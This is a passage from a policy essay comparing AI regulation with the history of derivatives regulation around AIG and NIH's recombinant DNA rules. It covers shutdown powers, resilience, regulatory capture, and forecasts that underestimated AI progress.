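Swaps had a few related uses and a limited set of customers, whereas AI has uses in almost every occupation. Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, a study for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, compare AI with finance, medicines and carbon emissions. They conclude that these fields "do not map neatly onto AI regulation", but they borrow something from each. Medicines regulators test products for safety before sale, and bank supervisors run stress tests to see how a bank would cope in a slump. AI probably needs both kinds of test, because some of its dangers come from a single product and others from many people relying on the same one.

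Losses on swaps were financial, so collateral or extra capital could have covered them. Some feared harms from AI, such as a deliberately spread disease or an attack on a power grid, would injure people who have no contract with the developer, and collateral would not undo them. The collateral rule that would have done most to restrain AIG therefore has no direct equivalent in AI. Developers could carry insurance, but it mainly compensates victims and works poorly when the damage would bankrupt the insurer too.

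A central bank can also rescue a financial firm, as the Federal Reserve rescued AIG. A loan would not help with a dangerous AI model, but officials may be able to have the model shut off, depending on how the developer released it. If customers use it over the internet, the developer can suspend access, as Anthropic did with its newest models in June 2026 when the Commerce Department required it to. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, however, nobody can recall every copy. Under the option-value reasoning, publishing a powerful model's weights is therefore the step that most needs examination in advance.

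Paech's advice about emergencies applies to models that a developer can still switch off. Officials improvised when Lehman Brothers failed, but they followed prepared procedures when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, and the outcome was more orderly. A similar plan for AI would specify who can order a shutdown, which hospitals or utilities depend on the model, and what they would use instead.

### Resilience

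Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put more effort into preparing the rest of society. They consider AI a transformative technology whose abilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organizations to change more slowly, which will limit how fast AI affects society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials will still take years unless they are reformed. Two of them set out part of this view in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which describes even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

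They criticize both people who focus mainly on slowing AI down and people who want to protect existing institutions from change. They argue that capable models will remain widely available, so society needs defenses that do not depend on controlling the models or their developers. They call resilience the most neglected of these defenses.

The derivatives record supports preparing for failures without relying on predicting them. Regulators did not foresee AIG's losses, but the crisis would have been milder if the firms that bought credit protection from AIG had held enough capital to absorb its default. Capital and collateral rules like those adopted after 2008 limit the damage whichever firm fails. The equivalents for AI include software that its owners update quickly and hospitals that can keep working when a computer system goes down.

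If organizations adopt AI slowly, regulators may have longer to act than the progress of the models suggests. But this applies less to misuse, because a hospital may need years to approve a new system, while a criminal can start using a downloaded model the same day. That speed may be part of the reason AI-assisted attacks rose so fast in the fall of 2026. Institutional reform is slow too, so Kapoor and colleagues' argument is also a reason to start it early.

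### When companies ask for rules

In 1998 the swaps industry fought the CFTC's questions, but on September 12, 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). They signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. By early December Congress had passed no new law (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In the meantime leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed stricter limits, and Microsoft's head of AI had said there was "no path forward without regulation".

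David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argues that it imposes fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb but small companies cannot. If a compulsory audit cost $5 million, it would take 0.5 percent of the revenue of a company with $1 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a company with $10 million. Sacks is especially concerned about the many small custom models that businesses are building for their own use.

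Legislators can answer much of this objection by exempting developers with low revenue, as California and New York do for their main duties. They can also place the duties on the company that builds a general model rather than on most businesses that adapt it. But an exemption based on revenue leaves a gap. VandeHei and Allen report that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customize until few safeguards remain. A better exemption would end once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, however small its developer.

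Gruver also suspects that leading AI companies favor government regulation because it protects them from new rivals, and proposes a self-regulatory body instead. Such a body would give the same companies a large part in writing the rules, so it would need protection against capture at least as much as an agency does. Gruver does call for strong legal limits to stop the body from becoming a cartel.

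NIH faced a similar complaint in the 1970s, when the biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that it both funded and regulated research on recombinant DNA. Fredrickson opened the advisory committee's meetings to the public and published its records. From 1978 the committee also included more people from outside science, which Fredrickson accepted reluctantly and later supported. Congress could require any AI regulator to do the same, while keeping trade secrets and dangerous details private.

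The derivatives case suggests that capture is a risk in deregulation as well as in regulation. Swap dealers asked for a law, and the one they got removed regulators' powers. AIG chose its own supervisor. An industry's support for a bill is weak evidence that the bill is good, so legislators have to check which companies would bear its costs and what it would stop them from doing.

### Progress that outran the forecasts

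Regulators who wait for clearer evidence are also relying on a forecast, because they assume they will have time to act later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, including on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
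| Longest task AI completes 80 percent of the time, measured by the hours a person would need | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024) | September 2026 |

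Some of Todd's earlier forecasts missed, and Todd blames two mistakes: expecting that a recent speed-up might fade, and assuming that progress adds a fixed amount to a score. Early scores tend to multiply instead, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. Forecasters have also misjudged individual models. Kolt and colleagues recall that the mathematician Terence Tao expected FrontierMath's problems to resist AI "for several years at least". Earlier models had solved 2 percent of them, but OpenAI's o3 model soon solved more than 25 percent.

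Forecasting errors matter more when rules take a long time to write. Suppose an agency needs two years to write a rule and forecasters expect a dangerous ability in four years, so the agency waits two years to start. If progress runs at one and a half times the forecast speed, the ability arrives after two years and eight months, and the rule is 16 months late. If progress runs at two-thirds of the forecast speed, the rule is two years early. Companies would then pay for two years of unnecessary compliance, which is usually easier to bear than 16 months without protection from irreversible harm.

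However, Todd scored forecasts of what AI can do and how much it earns, not forecasts of the damage it causes. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' view that society changes more slowly than the models. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. The table mostly covers things that are easy to measure, so it may overstate how fast AI is improving at everything else. Eighteen months is also a short period, and forecasters who have just been too cautious may overcorrect.

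Even so, the record makes waiting riskier for dangers that depend directly on what a model can do, such as help with hacking or with making a biological weapon. It matters less for harms that develop as organizations adopt AI, because regulators can watch that adoption. For the direct dangers, an agency can avoid relying on a forecast date by writing the rule in advance and having it take effect when a model reaches a set score on an outside test. The rule should also state what evidence would justify loosening it, which the 1976 NIH guidelines failed to do.
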